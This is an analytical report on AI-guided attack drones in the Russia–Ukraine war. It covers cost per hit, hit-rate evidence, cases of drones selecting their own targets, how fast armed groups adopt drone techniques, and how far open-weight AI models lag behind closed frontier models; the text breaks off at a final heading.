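
The average cost of a hit is the drone's price divided by its probability of hitting. Azhnyuk says the TFL-1 raises the price by about 10% and multiplies the number of hits by two to four. If so, it cuts the cost per hit by about 45% when hits double and about 72% when they quadruple.

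The table applies this to Vyriy's $448 drone, which implies about $407 for the same drone without the module. It assumes that one in five unguided drones hits its target, the rate pilots gave the Wall Street Journal.

| Drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand, $407 | 20% | 5 | $2,036 |
| Guided, $448, twice the hits | 40% | 2.5 | $1,120 |
| Guided, $448, three times the hits | 60% | 1.7 | $747 |
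| Guided, $448, four times the hits | 80% | 1.25 | $560 |

The module pays for itself in saved drones alone if it raises the hit rate by more than a tenth, for example from 20% to just over 22%. So there is still a case for buying it even if its makers greatly exaggerate its benefits.

The gain depends on the pilot's skill. A pilot who already hits half the time can't become four times as accurate. Raising the hit rate from 50% to 80% cuts the cost per hit by about 31%, much less than a beginner would save. Skilled pilots therefore have less reason to adopt the module than the average figures suggest, and less than the army as a whole.

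Night attacks are another exception. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* lists a drone that combines the TFL-1 with a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias, about 2.6 times the price of Vyriy's daytime model. The airframes differ, so the camera may not explain the whole gap, but here too night vision is still expensive even though the computing has become cheap.

### How far to trust the hit rates

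Bondar's interviewees put the success rate at 10 to 20% with manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation, so a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. People from several military organisations and companies that use or sell the technology agreed on these figures, but nobody has published a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against the same targets.

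The claims also mix the rate at which drones get close enough for the pilot to lock on with the rate at which they hit after the lock. Oleksii Babenko, Vyriy's chief executive, said in 2024 that about nine in ten of its drones hit once the autopilot had taken over. But Russian jamming had begun to cut the video signal before pilots could lock on. A 90% hit rate after the lock gives an overall rate of 45% if half the drones get that far, and 81% if nine in ten do. The module guides the drone only after the lock, so its value to a unit depends on where the enemy puts the jammers.

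This would explain why early users reported such different results. Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, summarises a Le Monde report from November 2025 in which one unit hit its targets with all of its first ten launches. Another unit, the Nemesis brigade, succeeded in about half of its first 20 strikes. Chance could also explain much of the difference. A module that hits 80% of the time would hit ten targets in a row about one time in nine, and 20 strikes are too few to estimate a success rate to within 20 percentage points.

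In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI-guided drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on small front-line drones. The main difficulty was getting a quadcopter close enough to lock on to a target. Once locked on, the drone had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Both armies were putting more effort into fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a thin cable that cannot be jammed.

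Much of this is compatible with Bondar's findings. She too wrote that AI had taken over only some functions, and the manufacturer's trouble getting close enough is the problem that lowers the overall rate in the calculation above. Only the complaint about moving targets conflicts with the companies' claims.

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry reported that it had tested self-guidance systems from seven companies (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). It was the first trial in which rival makers faced the same scenario and pass mark. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A company needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven passed.

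A drone that hits with probability *p* passes such a test with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If all seven systems hit half the time, six or more would pass about one time in sixteen. If all hit 70% of the time, six or more would pass slightly more than half the time. So the better systems probably hit moving vehicles on a test range well over half the time, once they reach them. The ministry's account does not mention jamming, the reason for building the modules.

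### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, equal to about half a per cent of that output. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number of AI-enhanced drones might be much higher. She expected the military to want AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025.

The size of that share matters as much as the hit rate. If a fraction *s* of all drones has guidance and each guided drone gets *k* times the hits, total hits rise by a factor of 1 + *s*(*k* − 1). At half a per cent and four times the hits, the total goes up by 1.5%, too little for anyone to notice across a front. At half the fleet it goes up 2.5 times. (Breaking Defense wrote of a twelve-fold rise in killing power, which is far too high unless the number of drones also grows several times over.)

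In September 2025 Azhnyuk predicted that most front-line drones would have such guidance within six to nine months. That looks too optimistic. Ukraine's industry can build more than eight million FPV drones a year, or about 670,000 a month, so the "tens of thousands" with TFL modules are roughly 3 to 14% of capacity. The guided share of drones actually built is higher once other companies' modules are counted, and higher still if production is below capacity. But at full capacity, a majority would require more than 300,000 guided drones a month.

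Use of AI guidance has still grown fast. The defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, and that units use more than 70 different systems with AI or computer vision. It does not give the number of strikes in January. Part of the rise may also come from better record-keeping, because units earn more for reporting guided hits. Ukraine rewards confirmed strikes with points that units spend on equipment, and a hit with a guided drone earns an extra point worth about 10,000 hryvnias, more than half the price of Vyriy's drone.

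### Who picks the target

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further human intervention. A drone with the TFL-1 does not qualify, because the pilot selects every target. The Fourth Law calls this Level 1 and has planned four more stages, in which drones will first drop bombs and fly home instead of crashing into the target, then find targets by themselves, then navigate without satellites, and finally take off and land unaided.

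Most of the software for finding targets already exists. ZIR's module automatically detects soldiers, vehicles and artillery and locks on from a kilometre away. Making detection reliable is harder. An engineer in the Nemesis brigade told Le Monde that recognising soldiers on foot is especially difficult without advanced optics. Mistakes also matter more when no person has looked at the target first.

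*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that AI in the war had mainly helped people work faster while they kept control of lethal decisions. In September 2026, the defence ministry said the same of Ukraine's guided drones. A few cases now go further, and the evidence for them varies.

The earliest reported case is a Ukrainian test in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarising a New Scientist report, says that operators sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to attack whatever they found, and two Russian soldiers died. The account comes from the drones' manufacturer, two years after the event. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, published in the same journal in August 2026, still treated it as unconfirmed. It was a single test, and Ukrainian rules still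 prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

In May 2025 both sides appeared to have drones that select targets. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a carrier aircraft that releases two attack drones up to 300 kilometres away, and told the Kyiv Independent that AI "independently identifies and selects targets" for them. The Institute for the Study of War was unsure how autonomous the system was because it was still being tested on the battlefield.

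Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones of a new type a day, in groups of two to six. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies one such drone as the V2U. Ukrainian engineers who took apart intercepted V2Us found no equipment for communicating with an operator, but enough computing power to run target recognition.

The best-documented deaths came on 6 July 2026, when Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's (2026) summary of a New York Times investigation reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that investigators found NVIDIA Jetson Orin computers inside. These computers cost a few hundred dollars and are from the same family as the one on the Delft racing drone. Operators had directed one drone to the petrol station, where its software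 picked out a target, probably a propane tank. According to The Insider, the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tank.

The missing antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone at the end, but not that it chose its own target, since a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates has no pilot either. The evidence that the drone selected its target is the unencrypted code on its computer, which Ukrainian officials said showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other Molniya wrecks, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account is plausible and fits reports that Russia had been testing such drones around the city since May, but it relies largely on Ukraine's reading of the code.

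Even on that account, the machine only selected a target within a place that people had chosen. That is a smaller step toward autonomy than sending a drone to search a district for anything that resembles a soldier, but it still removed the last chance for a person to notice who was at the pumps.

Ukrainian developers are moving the same way. Azhnyuk's other company, Odd Systems, is testing drones that fly a whole route alone and attack targets that match a stored database. The drones can attack only inside a preset zone, which should keep them away from civilians and the soldiers who launched them. Ukraine has so far had people pick the targets for long-range strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. Fedorov says its forces are already testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. By late August 2026 nobody had reported any deaths from those tests.

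## How quickly do enemies and armed groups get the same weapons?

Russia and Ukraine have tended to match each other's new drones within about six months. Armed groups have taken longer, roughly a year and a half to two years, to adopt techniques from that war. None of the groups described below has yet been reported to use self-guidance.

### From one army to its enemy

Engineers can identify a captured drone's hardware almost at once. They can measure the frame, read the part numbers and order the same motors and cameras. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) says that replicating a design takes only weeks, but adds that both sides encrypt their software. Ukraine's VGI-9 guidance system also requires a PIN code before each mission, and CSIS reports that anyone who captures the drone without the code cannot use its targeting function.

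These locks protect less than they seem to, because neither side needs the other's code. Like The Fourth Law's module, Russia's V2U reportedly relies on a version of the free detector YOLO. Ukraine also trains its recognition models to find Russian equipment, so a model Russia stole would be trained on the wrong vehicles. Some drones carry unlocked code anyway, as the unencrypted Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia did.

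The lag for guidance software therefore depends on how fast each side can develop its own version. The table shows when each side reached four capability levels. Most dates come from the Institute for the Study of War, and DroneXL (2026) gives the month of Ukraine's first fibre-optic combat drone.

| Capability level | First side | Second side | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine vision that steers a drone to its target | Russia's Lancet-3, second half of 2023 | Ukrainian demonstration, March 2024 | 3 to 8 months |
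| Fibre-optic control | Russia, mid-2024 | Ukraine, December 2024 | About 6 months |
| Small self-guiding drones in series production | Ukraine's Vyriy, November 2024 | Russia's Tyuvik, May 2025 | About 6 months |
| Drones said to select their own targets | Russia's V2U, May 2025 | Ukraine's carrier drone, May 2025 | Under a month |

Defense.info estimates that Russian changes follow Ukrainian ones by three to six months. The lags in the table are consistent with that length, but Russia was first in three of the four rows. Being first with the Lancet initially gained Russia little because the lock-on feature had glitches in late 2023 and early 2024. According to CSIS, later upgrades reportedly improved it, and one operator describes switching on an AI aid for the final approach.

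The date for Russia's small self-guiding drones is the least certain. Developers showed the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that flies itself to a target an operator has picked, in June 2024 and started series production eleven months later. But the Molniya may have had self-guidance earlier. Volunteers first built this foam and plywood aircraft in garages, and reports of its use at the front began in May 2024, when it cost about $300. CSIS describes a simple homing system even on basic versions, in which the operator marks a target and the software follows whatever stands out and moves. CSIS doesn't date the feature, but if the first Molniyas had it, Russia had cheap self-guidance six months before Vyriy's first production run.

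Russia has since come to launch more Molniyas than Lancets, which cost around $50,000 each. In September 2025 it launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and about 400 Lancets.

The V2U changed quickly too. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-phone modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication. In one of the earliest reports about the drone, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 when they came across a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision that the drones made as a group, but an operator may have redirected them, since V2Us still had modems a month later.

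Enemies can counter a new weapon well before they copy it. Defense.info reports that Russian forces needed a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation in early 2023, but as little as two or three days by 2024 or 2025. The shorter time is plausible for retuning a jammer or hanging a net, but new hardware takes longer, as the war's best-known drone shows.

### The Shahed and its copies

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian propeller drone that flies a programmed route of up to about 1,500 kilometres and explodes on a fixed target. An armed group used this type of drone before any large army did. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, the Houthis, Yemeni rebels whom Iran supplies, first launched it against Saudi Arabia in 2019.

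Russia received its first shipment of Iranian drones in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered the first wreck on 13 September. About two months later, Russian officials completed a $1.75 billion deal in Iran to build the drone in Russia, where it is called the Geran. The factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, assembled its first ones from Iranian parts. In 2023 a second factory, in Izhevsk, began building a version with Russian electronics and a Chinese copy of a German engine that Iran had also copied.

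Russia went from buying the Shahed drone to building it in about a year, with Iran's help. The United States had no such help and took longer, although the Shahed is a simple machine. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment*, the Arizona company SpektreWorks first made a practice target based on the Shahed, the FLM-136, and then an attack version called LUCAS. Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) reports that US Central Command announced its first squadron of these drones in early December 2025. The squadron first used them in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran, which responded with a wave of Shaheds (Defense One, *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran*, 2026).

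That is three years and five months after the first wreck in Ukraine, and more than six years after the Houthi attacks. China displayed a lookalike, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024, but the display doesn't establish that the drone is in service. Cost explains little of the American delay. LUCAS costs about $35,000, and a Shahed costs between $20,000 and $70,000, according to an expert quoted in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). The United States already had much more expensive cruise missiles that could do the job, and it was not losing a war for lack of a cheaper weapon.

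A copy of the airframe also goes out of date, because the original keeps changing. Ukraine jams the satellite signals that a Geran uses to navigate. The drone's antenna combines the signals from several receiving elements so that those from the jammer's direction cancel out. An antenna with *n* elements can resist *n* − 1 jammers, so the Iranian original, which had four, could resist three. By January 2025 Gerans carried a Chinese antenna with eight elements, and by March there was a version with sixteen. A copy of the 2022 model would be easy to jam over Ukraine today.

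Some changes spread through Russia's own drone fleet more slowly than they would have reached an enemy. In November 2023 someone taped a mobile-phone modem to the tail of a Geran so the drone could transmit its position. Almost every Geran had one by June 2025, nineteen months later. Radios that let the drones relay signals for one another spread faster, starting in the summer of 2025 and reaching every version by early 2026.

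### Fibre-optic drones reach Lebanon

A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands out and the video back. It sends no radio signal for the enemy to jam or detect. Armies have used the same idea to steer missiles by wire for decades. The cable is also an easier answer to jamming than terminal guidance, which needs a processor and trained software. However, the spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the cable can snag or break.

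Russia was the first to use such drones in large numbers, against the Ukrainian troops who entered its Kursk region in August 2024. In June 2025, Ukraine was still trying to catch up with Russian production.

The next well-documented user of fibre-optic drones was Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran backs. One of its attack videos shows that it had ordinary radio-controlled FPV drones by September 2024, but Israel could jam those. Defence analyst Ryan Brobst said in *Hezbollah Ramping Up FPV Drone Attacks On IDF In Lebanon* (Altman, 2026) that the group was unlikely to have had many fibre-optic drones in 2024, because Russia and Ukraine were only starting to deploy them. Israeli officers predicted that year that Hezbollah would adopt them.

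A ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah began on 27 November 2024. Hezbollah later claimed in its newspaper, Al Ahed, that it had converted its drones to fibre-optic control during the 15 months that followed. Fighting resumed on 2 March 2026. On 26 March the group released its first footage of an apparent FPV attack in the new round of fighting. Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* cites Israeli defence officials who counted 160 drone launches by the end of April, 90 of them with fibre-optic cable. By early June the cable-guided drones had killed at least ten Israeli soldiers and one civilian.

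About 19 months passed between Kursk and that first footage. Hezbollah probably had the drones sooner, since it had little chance to use them during the ceasefire. If fighting had resumed in mid-2025, Hezbollah might have used the same arsenal after a year. The 15-month claim comes from Hezbollah, which has good reason to present its weapons as the product of patient planning. But the claim fits Israeli reports from the ceasefire period that the group was concentrating on drones.

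An Israeli military official told the Associated Press that the conversion takes little more than an off-the-shelf drone, a small amount of explosives and cable that anyone can buy. Hezbollah also had a strong motive, because the fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024 closed a major supply route, and small parts are much easier to smuggle in than missiles.

The copies don't perform as well as the originals. DroneXL reports that Israeli officials told the New York Times that Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones reach about 12 miles, compared with roughly 50 miles for some drones in Ukraine. Hezbollah claims 50 kilometres (31 miles) for one model. Ukrainian manufacturers claimed 40 to 50 kilometres (25 to 31 miles) in May 2025, so if the Israeli figure is right, Hezbollah was at least ten months behind on range when it began using the drones.

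That gap may be due more to cost than to know-how. A Ukrainian operator reported in May 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to about $2,500, which is more than five times the price of Vyriy's self-guiding drone. But Israeli officials said in June that they feared Hezbollah had obtained drones with a range of 60 kilometres.

### What other armed groups have

The Islamic State turned shop-bought drones into weapons on a large scale before most armies did. In 2014 it filmed Tabqa air base in Syria from a drone before capturing the base. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, its drones dropped grenades, corrected mortar fire and scouted routes for car bombs. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers later used the same methods on a far larger scale.

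Other armed groups were slow to follow. JNIM, an al-Qaeda-aligned coalition in the Sahel, first used drones in 2023, six years after Mosul, according to *From the Middle East to the Sahel* (Muresan, 2026). It relies mainly on DJI camera drones, some of which cost $500 to $700. In February 2025 its fighters used small FPV drones in Burkina Faso to drop bombs made from plastic bottles, about two years after Ukraine began using FPV drones in large numbers. More than 100 cases of drone violence by the group have been recorded.

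Muresan argues that a tactic invented in Yemen or Lebanon can reach groups in Mali or Nigeria within months, through encrypted messages and a few experienced fighters who moved to Africa. Instructions may well travel that fast, but JNIM's dates show that the group took years to use them.

Mexican cartels began using drones heavily in the early 2020s. *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that researchers at NCITE, an American counterterrorism centre, counted 221 cartel attacks involving drones from 2020 to 2025. In March 2024, La Nueva Familia Michoacana dropped more than 40 explosives on several towns in 72 hours to drive people out. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has its own workshops and dedicated operators. The cartels buy most of what they need through ordinary shops.

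NCITE estimates that the cartels carried out about 13% of drone attacks by groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations, which implies roughly 1,700 attacks in all. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90% of armed groups' drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. Both figures can be right only if they cover different groups or years, so neither is a good guide to where drones are spreading fastest.

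Myanmar's rebels, who took up arms after the 2021 coup, used cheap commercial drones and home-made fixed-wing aircraft against army bases and supply lines. Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group calls the country the most active drone theatre after Ukraine. Here too the army lagged behind, catching up only in 2024 and 2025 with Chinese and Russian support. By October 2025 the fighting involved FPV attack drones and fibre-optic cables, but Horsey doesn't specify which side had the cables.

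These groups all have drones, but they differ in airframes, jam-proof links and self-guidance. A dash in the table means that none of the sources above reports the feature, which is weaker evidence that a group lacks it than a search that found nothing.

| Group | Cheap airframes | Jam-proof links | Self-guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Mosul | Camera drones with grenades, 2016–17 | – | – |
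| JNIM | Camera drones, 2023; FPV drones, 2025 | – | – |
| Mexican cartels | Camera drones and modified models, from 2020 | – | – |
| Myanmar's rebels | Commercial and home-made drones | In the war by October 2025, side unclear | – |
| Hezbollah | FPV drones by 2024 | Fibre-optic cable, spring 2026 | – |

Drone airframes have spread furthest because anyone can order them. Control cables, which can't be jammed, spread to groups whose enemies jam radio signals. Hezbollah adapted its drones to resist jamming by one of the world's best electronic warfare forces. A group that can fly an ordinary camera drone over an army post without losing the signal gains little from a cable.

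Self-guidance meets a weaker demand still, because a cable solves the same jamming problem and keeps the pilot in control. It is also harder to assemble from retail parts. Guidance modules are cheap, but fitting one to a new drone design can take weeks, and a captured one may be locked. (A Houthi Shahed does fly alone for hundreds of kilometres, but it flies to coordinates that someone entered beforehand and doesn't look for a moving target.)

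A friendly government could remove these obstacles in one delivery. Ukrainian intelligence reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and some 20 operators to HTS, the Syrian rebel group that helped bring down Assad in December 2024. *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), an analysis by the US Army command T2COM, concludes that Iran is studying the AI-enabled weapons used in Ukraine. Iran has armed the Houthis and Hezbollah, so how soon they get self-guiding drones may depend mostly on when Iran has some to spare.

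### Quiet spells and sudden bursts

Some terrorism researchers explain the timing of changes in armed groups' drone use with punctuated equilibrium, the idea from evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. On their account, armed groups only experimented with drones until 2014, when the Islamic State set off a burst of change that lasted until about 2018. Most groups spent the next six years repeating its methods, with the long-range Houthi drones as the main exception. In early 2025, the researchers expected the war in Ukraine to start another burst.

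The dates fit the account if we count new techniques. Between 2018 and 2024, the main new techniques, apart from the Houthis', were better versions of a camera drone with a grenade. Then HTS used FPV attack drones in late 2024, and JNIM flew FPV drones in February 2025. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables were in use in Myanmar by October 2025, and Hezbollah was using them by the spring of 2026. In March 2026 FPV drones also hit a Black Hawk helicopter and an air defence radar at an American base in Iraq, and analysts suspect that Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia, carried out the attack. These five cases came within about a year and a half. Armed groups were also predicted to use AI to find targets and to fly coordinated swarms, but neither had happened in any of these cases.

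The number of groups using drones kept growing during the supposed plateau in new techniques. JNIM, the Mexican cartels and Myanmar's rebels all began using them as weapons between 2020 and 2023. Someone who judged the danger by new techniques alone would have missed most of the victims of those years.

The bursts may also reflect the timing of wars as much as the spread of weapons. Hezbollah's attacks and the one in Iraq came within weeks of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Both groups may have built up their stocks gradually and had no occasion to use them earlier, in which case the technology spread more steadily than the attacks suggest. Five cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

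A third explanation is supply, which is more useful for forecasting. The Islamic State's burst of drone use came soon after capable camera drones reached the shops. The present one followed the mass production of FPV parts and cable spools for Ukraine and Russia. Ukrainian factories now fit guidance modules in bulk. If the pattern holds, armed groups will get self-guiding drones once those modules, or Chinese equivalents, go on open sale.

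## How far behind the frontier are AI models that anyone can run?

Most measurements put the best downloadable AI models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. Models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card are about a year behind, and limited evidence suggests that models that run on phones are two years behind. These lags are shorter than most lags for drones, partly because copying a model costs almost nothing.

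### Epoch AI's estimates

The most widely used estimates come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale is arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points. From January to late May 2026, they trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

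Epoch AI's four-month estimate is the average lag over every day in the period. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Averaging over days gives a longer lag than averaging over release dates, because the lag grows every day until a better open model comes out.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5 in the data that Epoch AI published in September 2026. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass that level, in April 2025, so on 26 January 2026 open models were 9.4 months behind the frontier. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2. No closed model had scored higher than that before GPT-5, so a gain of 1.7 points cut the lag to 5.7 months.

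### Why 8 points took four months and not seven

Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 models that have set new records since September 2024. The line rises 14 points a year, so 8 points equals almost seven months of progress.

Most of the difference from the measured four months comes from Epoch's generous rule, which counts an open model as level with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of the resampled data. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.0. The best closed model that day scored 158.6, about 7.6 points higher. The table shows three ways to convert this gap into a time lag.

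| Calculation | What it uses | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in points divided by the trend | 7.6 points at 14 points a year | 6.5 months |
| Time since a closed model first scored higher | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Time since a closed model was first significantly better | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1, but its score and Kimi K2.6's are each uncertain by a point or two. If the errors are independent, Kimi K2.6 would outscore Gemini 3 Pro in about 8% of resamples, which is enough to count the two as level. It would outscore GPT-5.2 Pro in fewer than 1%.

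Requiring a strictly higher score gives six months over the whole period. The seventh month comes from the frontier moving faster than its trend. It climbed from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or 16.5 points a year. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes just under six months.

Models' scores also change as new benchmark results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the data behind the May estimate and 161.7 in the September data, while Kimi K2.6 fell from 151.6 to 151.0. The gap between them grew from 7.8 points to 10.7, although neither model had changed. Dividing a gap from May by a trend from September therefore mixes two versions of the scale.

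The October 2025 estimate is harder to believe. Seven points in three months would mean the frontier was advancing 28 points a year, but Epoch AI later estimated its pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Scores for older models are very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130 for the first version of GPT-4. If the October estimate used the 5% rule, open models could have counted as level with the frontier while they were several points behind. The increase from three months to four may therefore reflect better data more than a widening gap.

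An open model might plausibly match a closed one after four months, but six months is the better estimate of when it probably has.

### One model, two months behind or eight

Estimates of how far a model lags behind the frontier can differ by months depending on the test. The table lists five estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026. The two from the Epoch index are calculated from the September scores.

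| Tests | Closed model that starts the clock | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Those DeepSeek reported | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Epoch index, 5% rule | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.2 months |
| Epoch index, higher score required | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |
| US government tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The second estimate, by yaroslavvb, uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The last comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) assumes that each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of the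 five fields the benchmarks cover, such as hacking and mathematics.

On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, then the newest American model, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

DeepSeek's model did well on familiar tests. It answered 90% of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 91% for Opus 4.6, and 97% of competition mathematics problems, against 92%. But it fell behind on tests whose questions are not public. On PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether models can rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. On a set of abstract visual puzzles that only a few outsiders have seen, it scored 46%, against 63%.

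CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese rival, so its result may be biased. But it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also ran the model on chips it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Its estimate of an eight-month gap agrees with the stricter reading of the Epoch index.

In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models in general lagged the frontier by 4 to 6 months on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Software errors may account for part of the difference. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a subtle error in a company's software can lower the scores.

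Tuning to the public tests probably explains more of it. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do because they want to appear close behind, but calls it naive to attribute their success to that alone. In use, the open models are strong but less robust; for example, people have to restart long sessions more often.

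The lag may be even longer in work that has few good tests. Closed developers are spending huge sums on coding and have started moving into accounting, law and health care. Lambert expects open models to struggle to keep up in these newer fields because the training data is more private than code.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, narrowed the gap by almost any measure. It scores 157.3 on the Epoch index, a level the frontier passed 4.4 months earlier with GPT-5.4 Pro. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thought it was at least four months behind and guessed six. This was partly because Moonshot reported all its scores at maximum effort, which usually means far more text per answer than closed rivals use in similar tests. Kimi K3 did worse on hacking, where *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest closed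 models.

Six months is a reasonable central estimate of how far the best open models lag behind the frontier in 2026. It matches the stricter average on the Epoch index and thezvi's guess. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for hacking. However, the estimate is measured from when a closed model goes on sale. If a closed developer finishes a model three months before release and an open developer publishes within two weeks of finishing its own, the true lag is about two and a half months longer than the measured one.

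### Is the gap closing?

How far these models lag, and whether they are catching up, depends on the tests and the starting date. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at nearly ten months around DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks shows the opposite trend, with the gap smallest around DeepSeek's R1 and growing since. R1 came out less than four weeks after DeepSeek-V3, so the gap seems to shrink if measured from V3 and to grow if measured from R1.

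*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to open models' lag behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and extended it to zero on that date. The prediction was partly a joke. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match a proprietary model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

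A composite index can show the gap closing when most of the separate tests do not. According to Dborin, much of models' total improvement has been in coding. If open developers catch up fastest there, an index that depends heavily on coding will show a shrinking gap even if they progress more slowly elsewhere.

The measured gap also depends on the age of the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that every benchmark is the product of an era and that it is a mistake to judge all models by a single set. Lambert estimates that the field's attention moves to new kinds of task every 12 to 18 months. Open developers can then catch up on the old tasks while closed developers work on the next ones, for which good tests may not exist yet.

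Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures the lag by the length of task that a model can finish. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long each task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind the frontier. It also finds that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

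At those rates, the open models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection is no more reliable than the line that ended on 3 December. Small errors in either doubling time would move the date by many months, and a single strong closed release would push it back. The lag has probably stayed between roughly three and ten months since the start of 2025, with no trend that holds across different tests.

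When the frontier speeds up, open models fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the index rose by 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before they answer, and by 14 for those that do. A four-month lag therefore meant a gap of 2 points at the old pace and means a gap of almost 5 at the new one. The frontier has lately moved faster still. Globaia, which republishes the index, now puts the frontier at 174, while the September trend line reaches only about 169 in early December.

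### Downloading a model and running it

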